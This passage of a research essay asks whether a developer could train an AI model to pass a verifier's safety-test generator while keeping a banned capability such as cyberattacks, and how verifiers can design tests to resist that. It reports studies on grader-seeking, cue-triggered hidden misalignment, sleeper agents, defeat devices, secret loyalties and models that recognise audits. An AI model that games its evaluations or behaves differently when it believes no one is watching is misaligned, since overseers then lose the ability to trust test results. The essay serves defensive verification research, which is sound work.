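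The danger for a verifier is a model that behaves well on every probe because it correctly predicts what the judge will score highly. Training on a second or third generator wouldn't necessarily fix this, since the same strategy works on all of them. Such a model might also behave well in real use if it treats every user as a possible judge. Its behavior is much less certain when it predicts that nobody is scoring it.

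Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning pushes models in this direction. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it followed. Later versions sided more with the grader. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), argues that this is a natural result of training on outcomes, because attending to the grader is a reliable way to earn almost any reward.

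The run trained o3 for ability, so it doesn't show that safety training on varied probes would have the same effect. Jagadeesh and colleagues' varied training reduced reward hacking, which suggests that safety training need not have that effect. But good traits made up only 5% of that training, and their tests didn't distinguish a model that cares about honesty from one that has learned that graders reward it. Kutasov and colleagues don't think their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit rewards in training that encourages it.

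Training can also make a model's behavior depend on whether a request looks like a graded task. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that Anthropic trained a version of Claude on tasks that encouraged cheating, and that the model behaved normally on requests unrelated to grading unless the prompt made them look like graded tasks.

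## Judging whether unsafe behavior can be kept outside the tests

A developer who wants an unsafe model to pass needs it to behave safely on every test but keep its unsafe behavior elsewhere. Training for one can undo the other. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who were trying to make models safer, so readers have to consider how it applies to a developer who wants to preserve the unsafe behavior.

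### Getting a model to pass every probe

Behaving well on most probes isn't enough. The best honeypot training that Kutasov and colleagues reported left Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaving about 1% of the time, which 1,000 independent probes would almost certainly reveal. But Anthropic had no reason to keep training until the model never failed, and lower rates are clearly possible on at least one kind of probe, since Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate is close to zero.

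Training on safe answers can also make a model's answers less safe. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that four small open models gave misaligned answers about a subject more often after fine-tuning on good answers about it. For physical safety, the rate rose from 6.9% to 18.3% in one model and from 20.9% to 27.2% in another. A developer with a copy of the generator would notice the increase and could try again, so it is more likely to delay the developer than to stop them.

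### How often bad behavior spreads

A bigger obstacle is *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it misbehave on unrelated prompts. Researchers discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that didn't involve code.

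Training a model to behave unsafely on one subject can make it behave unsafely on others. This works against a dishonest developer, because the model would fail probes on many subjects. Mai and Kaczér (2026), in *ContextLift*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on bad security, legal or medical advice, and 34% to 38% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. At a 34% failure rate, ten independent probes have a 98% chance of producing at least one failure.

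But the spread doesn't always happen. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, twice each, and compared them with copies fine-tuned on secure code. Only two of the 12, both with over 200 billion parameters, became more misaligned both times. After fine-tuning on reckless medical advice, all 12 did, perhaps because such advice is closer to the topics of the test questions. Larger models were affected more in both experiments.

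In most of the insecure-code runs where misbehavior spread, the model had already learned nearly all of the narrow task. With medical advice, learning the task and the spread of misbehavior were much harder to separate. A verifier therefore can't rely on narrow bad training to cause wider misbehavior that tests would catch.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight open models on 13 kinds of bad training data. They excluded test items on the same subject as the training, then scored each model's shift toward misbehavior from 0 (no change) to 1 (constant misbehavior). Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to model size. The two newest models changed least. Qwen3.8 may have changed so little because the fine-tuning method reached only part of its unusual architecture. Ministral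 3 also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of ability, so its high score may partly reflect lost capability.

Their results also show that a test can miss the spread. On the eight questions that most researchers use, models fine-tuned on insecure code gave no misaligned answers on average, but they had moved 0.18 of the way toward always discriminating. A generator that covers only one kind of misbehavior could miss such a change.

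### Misbehavior that needs a cue

Misbehavior can also spread widely but appear only when a prompt resembles the bad training data. This is a form of *conditional misalignment*, misbehavior that appears only when the input has certain features. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that three common ways of preventing emergent misalignment can each leave conditional misalignment behind.

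Dubiński and colleagues diluted insecure code with ordinary helpful chat in various proportions and fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the mixtures. They asked the models eight open-ended questions 100 times each, such as how to make a quick buck or what they would do as ruler of the world. Even when 90% of the training data was insecure code, the share of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1.

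They asked the same questions again with an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, which resembles the insecure code data. The questions still had nothing to do with programming, but many more of the answers were misaligned:

| Insecure code in the training data | GPT-4o, with the cue | GPT-4.1, with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

These models appeared safe on a fairly easy test. A model that fails 0.4% of the time has only a 2% chance of passing 1,000 independent probes, and asking eight questions 100 times each tests far fewer situations than asking 800 different questions. A verifier might have identified some of these models as unsafe without knowing the cue.

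In the next experiment, the good and bad data looked much more alike. Dubiński and colleagues generated recipes that were poisonous whenever the dish contained fish or seafood and otherwise normal. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set in which 20% of the recipes were poisonous. The fine-tuned model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The rate was 4.3% when the user asked about making a quick buck in the maritime industry and 1.4% when the user asked about choosing historical guests for a seafood dinner.

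None of these questions asks for a recipe, so the model had learned something broader than giving poisonous fish recipes. It also did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, so this general test of truthfulness didn't reveal the problem. GPT-4.1 would have been less useful to a dishonest developer because it gave some misaligned answers to questions that didn't mention the sea, even when only 10% of the recipes were poisonous.

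The cues did not have to be exact. The GPT-4o models trained on code mixtures also gave misaligned answers when told that the user was a Python programmer. A DeepSeek model trained partly on bad security advice did so when asked to explain things to a complete beginner. A broad generator might include such cues by chance, but Dubiński and colleagues think that a tester who hasn't seen the bad data is unlikely to guess them.

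Another way to prevent emergent misalignment is *inoculation prompting*, which adds a statement to the training examples that makes the bad behavior acceptable or expected. Models trained this way mostly behaved well without the statement but misbehaved when the prompt contained a similar one. In one experiment, the training data matched Hitler's biography and came with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. When tested in the same answer format as the training data, some models called themselves Hitler even when told never to adopt unexpected characters. When told to be funny while roleplaying, some models never called themselves Hitler and others did so 90% of the time, although their training differed only in the random seed.

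Because the triggers are unpredictable, the verifier can't list them all in advance, and a developer can't be sure that none will turn up in a probe.

These were small fine-tuning experiments, but Dubiński and colleagues point to a similar result from Anthropic in a more realistic setting. After a model had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, safety training on chats removed its misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the misalignment remained on agent tasks.

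### What safety training wears away

The remaining method is to repair the model afterwards. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone, and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest chat. After training on 10,000 of these examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight questions. With the coding cue, 0.41% of its answers were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without the cue. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

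This result gives an honest developer reason to worry that a repaired model still has a hidden problem. It is mostly bad news for a dishonest developer who wants a model that carries out attacks on request, because the behavior appears only about once in 244 answers, even when the cue is present. Training on a generator could easily involve more examples than this experiment used. Anthropic's first attempt to train on imitation honeypots used about as many, and the model still misbehaved fairly often on the real ones. A developer aiming for no failures in 1,000 probes would probably have to train much harder, which might gradually remove the behavior it wanted to keep.

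Rare misbehavior can still matter if it is meant to cause harm rather than to follow orders. At a rate of 0.41%, the model would give about 4,100 misaligned answers to a million prompts with the cue.

How much the behavior erodes seems to depend on what the safe examples contain. Mai and Kaczér included safe examples in the same training run as the bad advice. When these examples were generic, the share of misaligned answers to ordinary questions fell to between 2% and 6%. But the misbehavior came back when the prompt began with a sentence about the user's situation, such as changing passwords at work. Mai and Kaczér then added situations like these to half of the safe examples without changing the answers. The table shows the share of misaligned answers when the test prompt contained such a cue.

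| Safe examples in the training | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic only | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| Half with a situation from everyday chats | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| Half with a situation from the bad training data | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

Even situations unrelated to the bad data helped a lot. A generator like Bloom writes a situation into every probe, so training on its probes might remove more of the hidden misbehavior than training on generic safe chats.

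However, these models still gave bad advice in 93% to 99% of their answers when asked about the subject of the bad training. The safe examples had removed most of the spread to other subjects but left the narrow behavior intact, which is what a dishonest developer would want. But none of the safe examples had shown the model a good answer to that kind of request. If two states ban models that carry out cyberattacks, the verifier's probes will ask for cyberattacks, and training on them would work against the banned behavior. To keep that behavior, the model would have to refuse the verifier's requests and accept very similar ones from its own operators.

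Deliberate training may also produce behavior that is harder to remove than an accidental side effect. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave when they saw a particular trigger. The behavior could survive later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training on inputs designed to bring it out. A verifier therefore can't use the 0.41% result to estimate how much of a deliberately trained behavior would remain.

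### The comparison with emissions cheating

Car makers have faced a similar temptation. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognized when a car was undergoing a laboratory emissions test. The software then adjusted the engine to pollute less than it did on the road. Regulators call such a component a *defeat device*. Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, argues that AI systems can contain defeat devices too, and sets three conditions:

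1. Some property of the input is more common in the test than in deployment, or less common.
2. The model's behavior depends on this property, and neither the model nor its operator discloses that.
3. The model does better on the test's stated criterion in the test than in deployment.

The definition doesn't require intent. The GPT-4o model trained on fish recipes would meet it if a fishing company deployed it after an ordinary safety test. A model that openly refuses a suspicious request would not, because the behavior isn't hidden. Ferrara also excludes models that merely do worse on unfamiliar inputs, like the Frogs agents that died on human-made levels. In practice, these failures are hard to distinguish from the behavior the definition covers, because they also depend on some property of the input.

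Ferrara classifies cases by what triggers the change, how the behavior changes and where the change came from. The trigger can be:

- the wording or layout of the prompt
- information around it, such as which service it came through
- who the model seems to be talking to
- the overall pattern of the inputs
- signs of monitoring

In response to a trigger, a model might hide an ability, refuse to answer, do better work than usual, display the values its evaluators are looking for, or switch to a different persona. Ferrara attributes 11 of 30 published cases to deliberate engineering and 19 to ordinary training pressure. These numbers don't show which origin is more common, because Ferrara chose at most two cases for each combination of trigger and change in behavior.

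A model that had learned a verifier's test generator would probably respond to the overall pattern of the inputs by displaying the values its evaluators want. Of the 30 cases, only Anthropic's accidental result with chats and agent tasks combines that kind of trigger with that kind of behavior.

In one of the engineered cases, Meta submitted an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to Chatbot Arena in April 2025, where it briefly ranked second, and released a different version to the public. A dishonest developer could also show the verifier one model and deploy another. This would be much easier than teaching a single model to behave in two ways, so a verifier should rule it out before worrying about a learned generator.

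Volkswagen's cheating came to light because researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions on the road. The equivalent for AI is comparing probes with real inputs, which may be much harder to arrange. Anyone can buy a car and drive it, but a rival state may never let a foreign agency see how it uses a model. Laboratory emissions tests also follow a fixed routine that simple software can recognize, while a good generator varies its probes, so a model has to learn what they have in common to recognize them.

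### From accidental gaps to a deliberate one

No published experiment seems to have tested the developer's whole plan by training a model to pass a broad safety-test generator while keeping a chosen unsafe behavior, then testing the model with new probes. Searches of research papers from 2026 found no such experiment. A company or state that had done this would have little reason to publish it.

The closest work is on behaviors that researchers hid deliberately. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, gave models of up to 32 billion parameters a secret loyalty to one politician. Audits based only on the models' outputs failed to detect the loyalty when the auditor didn't know which politician to ask about. This is closer to something a state might want than poisonous recipes are. But each Petri test consisted of only 20 audits, and the training didn't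 target Petri or any other generator. An AI monitor that read samples of the training data picked out the bad examples, though an outside verifier usually can't use such a monitor.

Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, built small models that got the same verdict as their safe originals on every test that didn't alter the model, but easily became unsafe when someone altered their internal state. They don't claim that ordinary prompts would bring out the harmful behavior, so their models are a better example of fragile safety than of unsafe behavior that a developer could use.

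Auditors can sometimes find hidden behavior. *AuditBench* (2026), which compares auditing tools on models with implanted behaviors, mentions an earlier exercise in which three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective.

The table compares these experiments with the case that should worry a verifier most.

| Case | Did someone hide the behavior deliberately? | Did training target the test? | Did the testers know what brings the behavior out? |
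|---|---|---|---|
| Dubiński and colleagues | No | No | Yes |
| Mai and Kaczér | No | No | Yes |
| Lamerton and Roger | Yes | No | In some of the audits |
| Jiang and colleagues | Yes | Only to match a safe model's outputs | Yes |
| A developer who has the generator | Yes | Yes | No |

A capable developer would have advantages that these researchers lacked or didn't use. It could run its copy of the generator as often as it liked and submit only a version that passed. It would also know how its own government planned to use the model, so it would know which real inputs the probes were least likely to resemble.

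However, the developer would need the behavior to be dependable. Giving misaligned answers in 22% to 43% of cases is alarming in a model that people trust, but it is too unreliable for a state that wants to use the model as a tool. Training on a broad generator's tests would also push the model toward good behavior on hundreds of subjects, and Jagadeesh and colleagues found that the effects of such training spread to other subjects and can be hard to undo. It is unknown whether this training would also remove a behavior that the developer was actively trying to preserve.

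The plan looks most feasible when the behavior is narrow and unlike anything the generator covers. Mai and Kaczér's models kept almost all of their bad advice because none of the safe examples dealt with the kind of request that prompted it. The plan looks hardest when the probes ask for the banned behavior itself in many different settings, because the model must then distinguish the verifier's requests from its operators' requests almost without error.

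## Choosing a test design that is harder to train for

A verifier can make a test harder to train for by choosing what the probes contain, who writes them and when the developer first sees them. Six design choices matter most, and a verifier will usually want to combine several because each guards against something different.

### Fresh draws and public randomness

Drawing fresh probes for each test stops a model from passing by memorizing items, and it takes almost no effort. Choosing the probes with public randomness, such as a lottery result, also stops the verifier from hand-picking unfair ones. But the verifier then can't keep the generator secret, because the developer needs it to check that the lottery result produced those probes. Neither method helps against a model that has learned the generator.

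### A broader generator

A generator that covers more situations leaves fewer gaps, but the verifier first has to find out what it misses. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, developed a way to measure this and applied it to three public safety tests for AI agents that use tools such as email and banking software. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads each case in the existing test and writes a safety rule specific enough to prevent the failure in that case.
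2. The researchers cut these down to a short list of rules that still deals with every case in the test.
3. A language model writes new cases for the same tools. It first lists sequences of tool calls that could go wrong, then invents users and situations around them.
4. The agent attempts the new cases while the researchers add the rules to its instructions one by one. The share of new cases that are still unsafe at the end shows how much the old test left out.

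With all the rules in its prompt, an agent running on GPT-4o-mini still behaved unsafely in 52% to 70% of the new cases in four settings from one of the tests, and in 13% to 19% in four settings from another. GPT-5, a stronger model, behaved unsafely in 7% to 13% of cases in five settings. The experiment resembles a situation where a developer has prepared an agent for everything in a known test, although putting rules in a prompt isn't the same as training. The results also depend on the agent, because a better one applies the same rules more widely.

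A verifier could run this audit on its own generator before using it. As Chen, Yan and colleagues generated more cases, the share of uncovered cases rose and then leveled off. The plateau shows only that one way of writing cases had stopped producing new failures.

Covering more kinds of situation also leaves fewer probes for each. If 1,000 probes cover 100 kinds of situation equally, each kind gets ten, and ten passes only put the failure rate for that kind below 26%.

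More variety in training can remove a shortcut the model learned by accident, as moving a few coins did for the CoinRun agents, but it may not remove one the developer trains in deliberately. An accidental shortcut lasts only until something in the training contradicts it. A dishonest developer can keep rewarding the banned behavior when its own operators ask for it. More varied probes have fewer features that distinguish them from operators' requests, but the developer needs only one, and it controls how its operators write.

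### A held-out generator

A *held-out generator* is a separately built generator that the developer has neither seen nor trained on. Ideally, a second team writes it from the text of the agreement without looking at the first generator. It should use different models from the first to write the scenarios, play the users and simulate the tools.

Changing the models may not be enough, because leading models tend to produce similar ideas, so the second team should also use a different method of writing tests. Chen, Yan and colleagues compared three ways of writing cases for the same set of health tools, which found unsafe behavior in GPT-4o-mini at rates of 20%, 22% and 70%. The highest rate came from the method that started from sequences of tool calls.

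The new probes can work even if the model still recognizes most of them. In the earlier example, the model misbehaves on 10% of the inputs it doesn't recognize. If it recognizes 95% of probes instead of 99.9%, its chance of passing 1,000 of them falls from 90% to below 1%.

The second team has to check that both generators measure the same thing. If one team counts a refusal to help with research as sabotage and the other doesn't, an honest model could pass one test and fail the other. If the developer can record a held-out generator's probes, it can also train the model on them, so the next test needs a new generator.

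This design fails if the two generators share a recognizable feature, such as unusually high stakes or tools that never break. The feature can be slight. For example, Gemini 3 seemed to recognize ARC puzzles from their rows of numbers.

### Fixing the model before choosing the generator

The verifier can also require the developer to finish the model before anyone chooses or writes the generator. To enforce this, the developer publishes a *cryptographic hash* of the weights, a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint. Anyone with the file can recompute the hash, but nobody can work backward from the hash to the weights. Changing a single number in the file gives a completely different hash, and there is no known practical way to make a second file with the same one. The test then goes like this:

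1. The developer publishes a hash of the weights and of everything else that affects the model's behavior, such as its standing instructions, filters and settings.
2. The verifier writes a new generator, or picks one by lot from several that it has kept secret.
3. The verifier tests the model after confirming that its hash matches.
4. Inspectors check that the model in use later on still has the same hash.

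If the generator leaks after the first step, the developer can no longer train the tested model on it. Even strict secrecy around the probes doesn't give the same protection, because secrets can leak while the developer is still training.

A hash identifies a file, but it can't show which file produced an answer from a remote server. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest running the model in a secure enclave that computes the hash itself, so that inspectors can compare the model in training, testing and deployment. They estimated that this was one to four years away and weren't sure that existing AI chips could withstand an attack by a state. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a public registry of signed test results, which would let users confirm that they are using the model that passed. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees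 for AI Compute* describes devices that could also prove that particular tests took place at regular intervals during training.

Even a company with no interest in hiding dangerous behavior might want to swap models. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* points out that the version that does best in an outside test may not be the most useful to customers.

The main drawback is delay, because every update needs a new test. Scher and Thiergart note that developers often change a model between outside testing and release, and suggest keeping a secure record of changes to limit how much the model can differ from the tested one. But even small changes can be unsafe, since brief fine-tuning on harmless examples can erase safe behavior.

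Freezing the model first also fails if the developer can predict the generator. If this year's generator produces last year's tests with new names and places, a developer who trained the model on the old tests has already prepared it for the new ones.

### An auditor that looks for the gap

In the first four designs, the tester chooses how to write probes before the model has answered any. An adaptive auditor like Petri's can follow up on anything odd in a reply, and Srivastava's theorems suggest this can help a lot.

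Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, used an auditor with rough information about what to look for. They had trained models on data that combined a harmless habit, such as answering in French, with dangerous advice about extreme sports. They wanted the models to learn the habit without becoming generally misaligned. Their method attaches a set of weights, the inoculation adapter, that already produces the bad behavior, so training puts less pressure on the rest of the model to learn it. They remove the adapter before anyone uses the model.

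The researchers used Petri's auditor to check whether some cue could still trigger hidden misbehavior. They told it the unwanted behavior and the subject of the training data, but instructed it not to ask for either directly. The auditor held 20 ten-turn conversations with each model. The researchers then took the 50 prompts that drew the most harmful responses from each model, pooled them, and tested every model on the whole pool.

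The pooled prompts didn't make the models trained with the simplest adapter significantly more misaligned than the original models. They did bring out more harm in models trained with inoculation prompting, which often leaves conditional misalignment, so the search could find at least some hidden misbehavior. Riché and colleagues still call the result weak evidence that the adapter models had no hidden cues, which seems right because 200 turns is a short search.

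A verifier usually won't know what the developer trained on, and a dishonest developer would lie if asked, but its staff might tell the truth. Scher and Thiergart think employee interviews and whistleblower protections could both be in place within a year. Pooling prompts is also worth copying, because a message that brings out bad behavior in one of a developer's older models may work on its newest one.

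An adaptive search doesn't give a failure rate, because its messages aren't independent draws. A violation is strong evidence, but it is hard to say how much a search that finds none proves. The tested state may also complain that the auditor pushed the model until it failed. The verifier can address both problems by running a random test to estimate the failure rate and a separate search to look for hidden behavior.

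Developers can also train a model on a public auditor, as Anthropic's experiment with Claude Sonnet 5 and Petri showed. The verifier should therefore write its own instructions for the auditor and keep them secret, and preferably change how the auditor works too.

### Probes that resemble real use

A model can't treat probes differently from real requests if the two look exactly alike. The UK's AI Security Institute tried to get closer to this with a version of Petri that imitates Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, being used inside Anthropic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) studied the requests that the real program sends and copied its tools and message patterns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared the resulting transcripts with ordinary Petri transcripts and judged the new ones less test-like 74% of the time.

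Souly and colleagues distinguish two reasons a model might recognize a test. The environment may seem artificial, for example because tool replies look fake, or the task may rarely come up in real use. To measure the effect of the environment alone, they took real tasks from the institute's use of Claude Code and reran them in the simulation. They showed models a real transcript and a simulated one and asked which was the test. Most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time.

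The results were different for scenarios that gave the model a chance to sabotage safety research. According to UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, models could still reliably tell these scenarios from ordinary use when asked. Without being asked, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 13% of cases, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 27%. When they could reason first, the rates were 17% and 36%. The researchers found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested, but they warn that a model might misbehave only when it is confident of getting away with it.

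A model's ability to recognize the task may matter less when the test is for a specific ban. If an agreement forbids models that carry out cyberattacks, a real violation also starts with a request for a cyberattack. The model would have to tell a test from real use by the surroundings, such as the tools and instructions, so the verifier should work hardest on making those realistic. That is easy for Claude Code, which the institute uses itself, but much harder for the systems of a rival state's cyber command.

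Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tested two ways of making Petri more realistic. The first uses extra computing power to improve the auditor's messages. Before each turn, the auditor drafts four messages and revises each twice, using advice from a copy of the tested model on how to make the message look more like real use. Copies of the tested model then compare the drafts in pairs until one is left. The second runs the tested model inside a real coding program, such as Claude Code, while the auditor controls what the model sees.

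The researchers showed a copy of the tested model one audit transcript and one real transcript, and asked it which was more realistic. The table shows how often it chose the audit. A rate of 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

| Tested model | General scenarios, ordinary Petri | General scenarios, extra computing | Coding scenarios, ordinary Petri | Coding scenarios, real coding program |
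|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Both methods helped, and using them together worked best in the coding scenarios, but the models could still usually spot the test. Running real coding tasks through the audits didn't solve this either. The best result for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 was below 20%, less encouraging than the institute's near-chance results with older models.

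An audit with the extra realism costs roughly as much as an ordinary audit run for about 235 turns instead of 30. When Ahlqvist and colleagues spent the money on more turns instead, the worst behavior they found was more concerning, but the conversations were less realistic. More turns are probably the better choice for a model that isn't trying to pass, but realism matters more for one that may have trained on the generator.

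More realistic audits also drifted from what they were supposed to test. For GPT-5.5, a score for how closely audits followed their scenario, on a 0 to 1 scale, fell from 0.88 to 0.73. This happened because GPT-5.5 took the scenario's purpose into account in only about 9% of its advice, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8.

The method also lets the tested model help write its own test. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign that models abused this, but none of their models came from a developer who was trying to cheat. Such a developer could train its model to prefer messages that it recognizes as probes. A verifier who doesn't trust the developer should get this help from another model, even if that model is worse at predicting what the tested model will notice.

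### Tests built from real conversations

OpenAI has gone further and used real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took de-identified ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of these simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and 99% to 100% of standard tests. OpenAI says it has started using the method in its safety reviews (*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, 2026).

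The method also predicts how often a model will misbehave after its release. For kinds of forbidden content whose rates changed substantially between models, it correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. But some predictions were far off. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The method predicted that this would happen 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test setup and the real service, and much less to changes in what users asked.

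Simulating agents is harder because their tools depend on files and websites that change. OpenAI had a language model imitate the tools for recorded coding sessions by its own staff. At first, another model asked to pick the real continuation chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance, when the imitating model was given the original session, a matching copy of the code, past tool replies and read-only access to online services.

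A developer would find this kind of test hard to exploit, because training a model to behave well on a large sample of real conversations is close to making it safe for ordinary users. But the test gives little evidence about unusual uses. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a sample of a million. A state's secret cyber operations wouldn't be in a sample of ordinary chats.

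Only the developer has the best data, which is recent private conversations, and a dishonest developer could leave out the revealing ones. Williams and colleagues therefore tried WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Predictions based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly identified which of two models would do better 64% of the time. An outside verifier could use WildChat for a rough check, but it is much less informative about agents than about chatbots.

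None of these studies tested a model that had been trained to recognize the tests, so a verifier should treat their realism scores as optimistic. It should also train a classifier to distinguish its own probes from real use, to see how easily a determined developer could do the same.

### When the tested state wants to inspect the generator

A state has good reasons to read a rival's generator before the test. The probes might be biased, for instance if ordinary political views count as unsafe. The rival might also use them to gather intelligence about military projects or the data behind the model. But the verifier also has good reason to refuse, because inspection reveals the generator, and the probes may contain secrets such as unknown ways to break into computers. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* calls this a mutual privacy problem, in which each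 side needs information that the other wants to keep private.

The tested state can guard against spying without reading the probes if it controls what information leaves the room. Both sides have this control in the secure enclave that Trask and colleagues tested. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes the earlier trial with Anthropic and the UK institute, in which each side could approve or deny every computation. If the verifier receives only the number of failures in 1,000 probes, it learns at most ten bits, too little to reveal many secrets.

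But reporting only a number also hides grading mistakes. In Souly and colleagues' tests, an automatic judge flagged some conversations as sabotage, but when people read a sample of these, all of them were false alarms. Both sides will therefore want someone to read the failures, which means revealing at least those probes.

Bias is harder to rule out without looking at the probes. As a compromise, the two states could jointly define a violation, list the permitted subjects and tools, and settle the scoring, while the individual probes stay secret. The developer would already learn the topic and format from these rules, so they should not come with sample probes. Trask and colleagues let each side share a mock version of its material so that the other can prepare its code. A verifier should base any mock test on an unrelated subject.

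Another compromise is for the verifier to publish a hash of the generator before the test and disclose the generator afterwards. The tested state can then confirm that the hash matches, check the generator for bias and contest the result. Each test uses up one generator. Disclosure also comes too late to stop spying, so it must be combined with limits on what leaves the enclave.

A cryptographic technique called *cut and choose* would let the tested state inspect generators before the test. The verifier prepares ten generators and publishes their hashes. Once the developer has fixed the model, the tested state picks nine at random to inspect, and the test uses the tenth. A verifier who slips in one unfair generator has a 90% chance of having it inspected and a 10% chance of using it in the test. The tested state will learn a lot about the tenth generator from the other nine, but by then the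 developer can no longer change the weights.

The best way out of the conflict is therefore to allow inspection of the generator only after the developer has fixed everything that affects the model's behavior. If the hardware also proves which model is answering, even a full inspection compromises the generator only for future tests, and the verifier would need a new one for the next model. The agreement would also have to limit the grounds for rejecting a generator, because otherwise a state could read each one and reject any that its model would fail. A neutral panel could rule on objections.

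Existing proposals for verifying AI agreements deal more with the security of tests than with this conflict. Scher and Thiergart think that proving which model is being tested and protecting both sides' secrets are fairly narrow technical problems, while making tests effective is a much longer scientific project. Writing in 2024, they warned against relying on the tests then available to show how a model tends to behave, partly because developers would probably interfere with the tests. Tests have since improved, but the most realistic ones still depend on data or access that a rival state would have to provide.

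They suggest that inspectors could work in a data center that both states trust, or that the states could together build an "evaluations bot", an AI system that runs the tests, reads the sensitive material and reports only the result. The bot could separate real violations from false alarms without revealing secrets. But the developer's state would know the bot well and could train models against it, so the verifier would need to give the bot secret instructions after the developer can no longer change the model.

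Inspectors could also check the training itself. Scher and Thiergart propose repeating parts of it to confirm that a model learned to follow agreed rules, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that states may want to know a model's training history as well as its behavior. With access to the training data, inspectors could look for the verifier's probes or imitations of them. States may find this more intrusive than any test. Such inspections also cover only models that a state declares, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that some checks would miss secret deployments, such as systems for cyberattacks.

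## Checking the results for signs that the generator was learned

When a model cleanly passes tests from a generator that the developer may have seen, the verifier can look for signs that the model learned the generator. Checks that need only the model's outputs are a sensible place to start, because they take few resources and work even if the developer never shares the weights.

### Comparing two generators

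The most informative of these checks is to test the same model on a held-out generator. Suppose the model fails none of 1,000 probes from the known generator and 12 of 300 from the held-out one. Its failure rate is then below about 0.3% on the known generator and 4% on the held-out one (95% interval about 2.3% to 6.9%). If the two rates were equal, the chance of all 12 failures falling among the 300 held-out probes would be about 1 in 50 million.

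Luck can't explain that difference, but the held-out generator's tests may be harder. The two generators probably use different models to write scenarios and play users, and those models have different strengths. Gupta and colleagues had the impression that Claude Opus 4.1 was best at drawing out bad behavior in conversation, while GPT-5 was better at simulating complex technical systems.

To find out, the verifier can run both generators on a reference model that never trained on either. The table shows two possible results.

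| Model | Known generator | Held-out generator | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 0 of 1,000 (0%) | 12 of 300 (4%) | 4 points |
| Reference model, if the generators are about equally hard | 120 of 3,000 (4%) | 150 of 3,000 (5%) | 1 point |
| Reference model, if the held-out generator is harder | 3 of 3,000 (0.1%) | 135 of 3,000 (4.5%) | 4.4 points |

If the reference model's gap is 1 point, the tested model's gap is 3 points larger, with a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 5.5 points. In that case, the tested model does unusually well on the known generator but hardly better than the reference model on held-out probes, so whatever made it pass had little effect elsewhere. If the reference model's gap is instead 4.4 points, the tested model's gap is not unusual.

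The reference model gets more probes because the verifier can run it privately and pays only for computing. With 1,000 known and 300 held-out probes, the interval in the first case would run from about −0.5 to 6.5 points, which includes zero.

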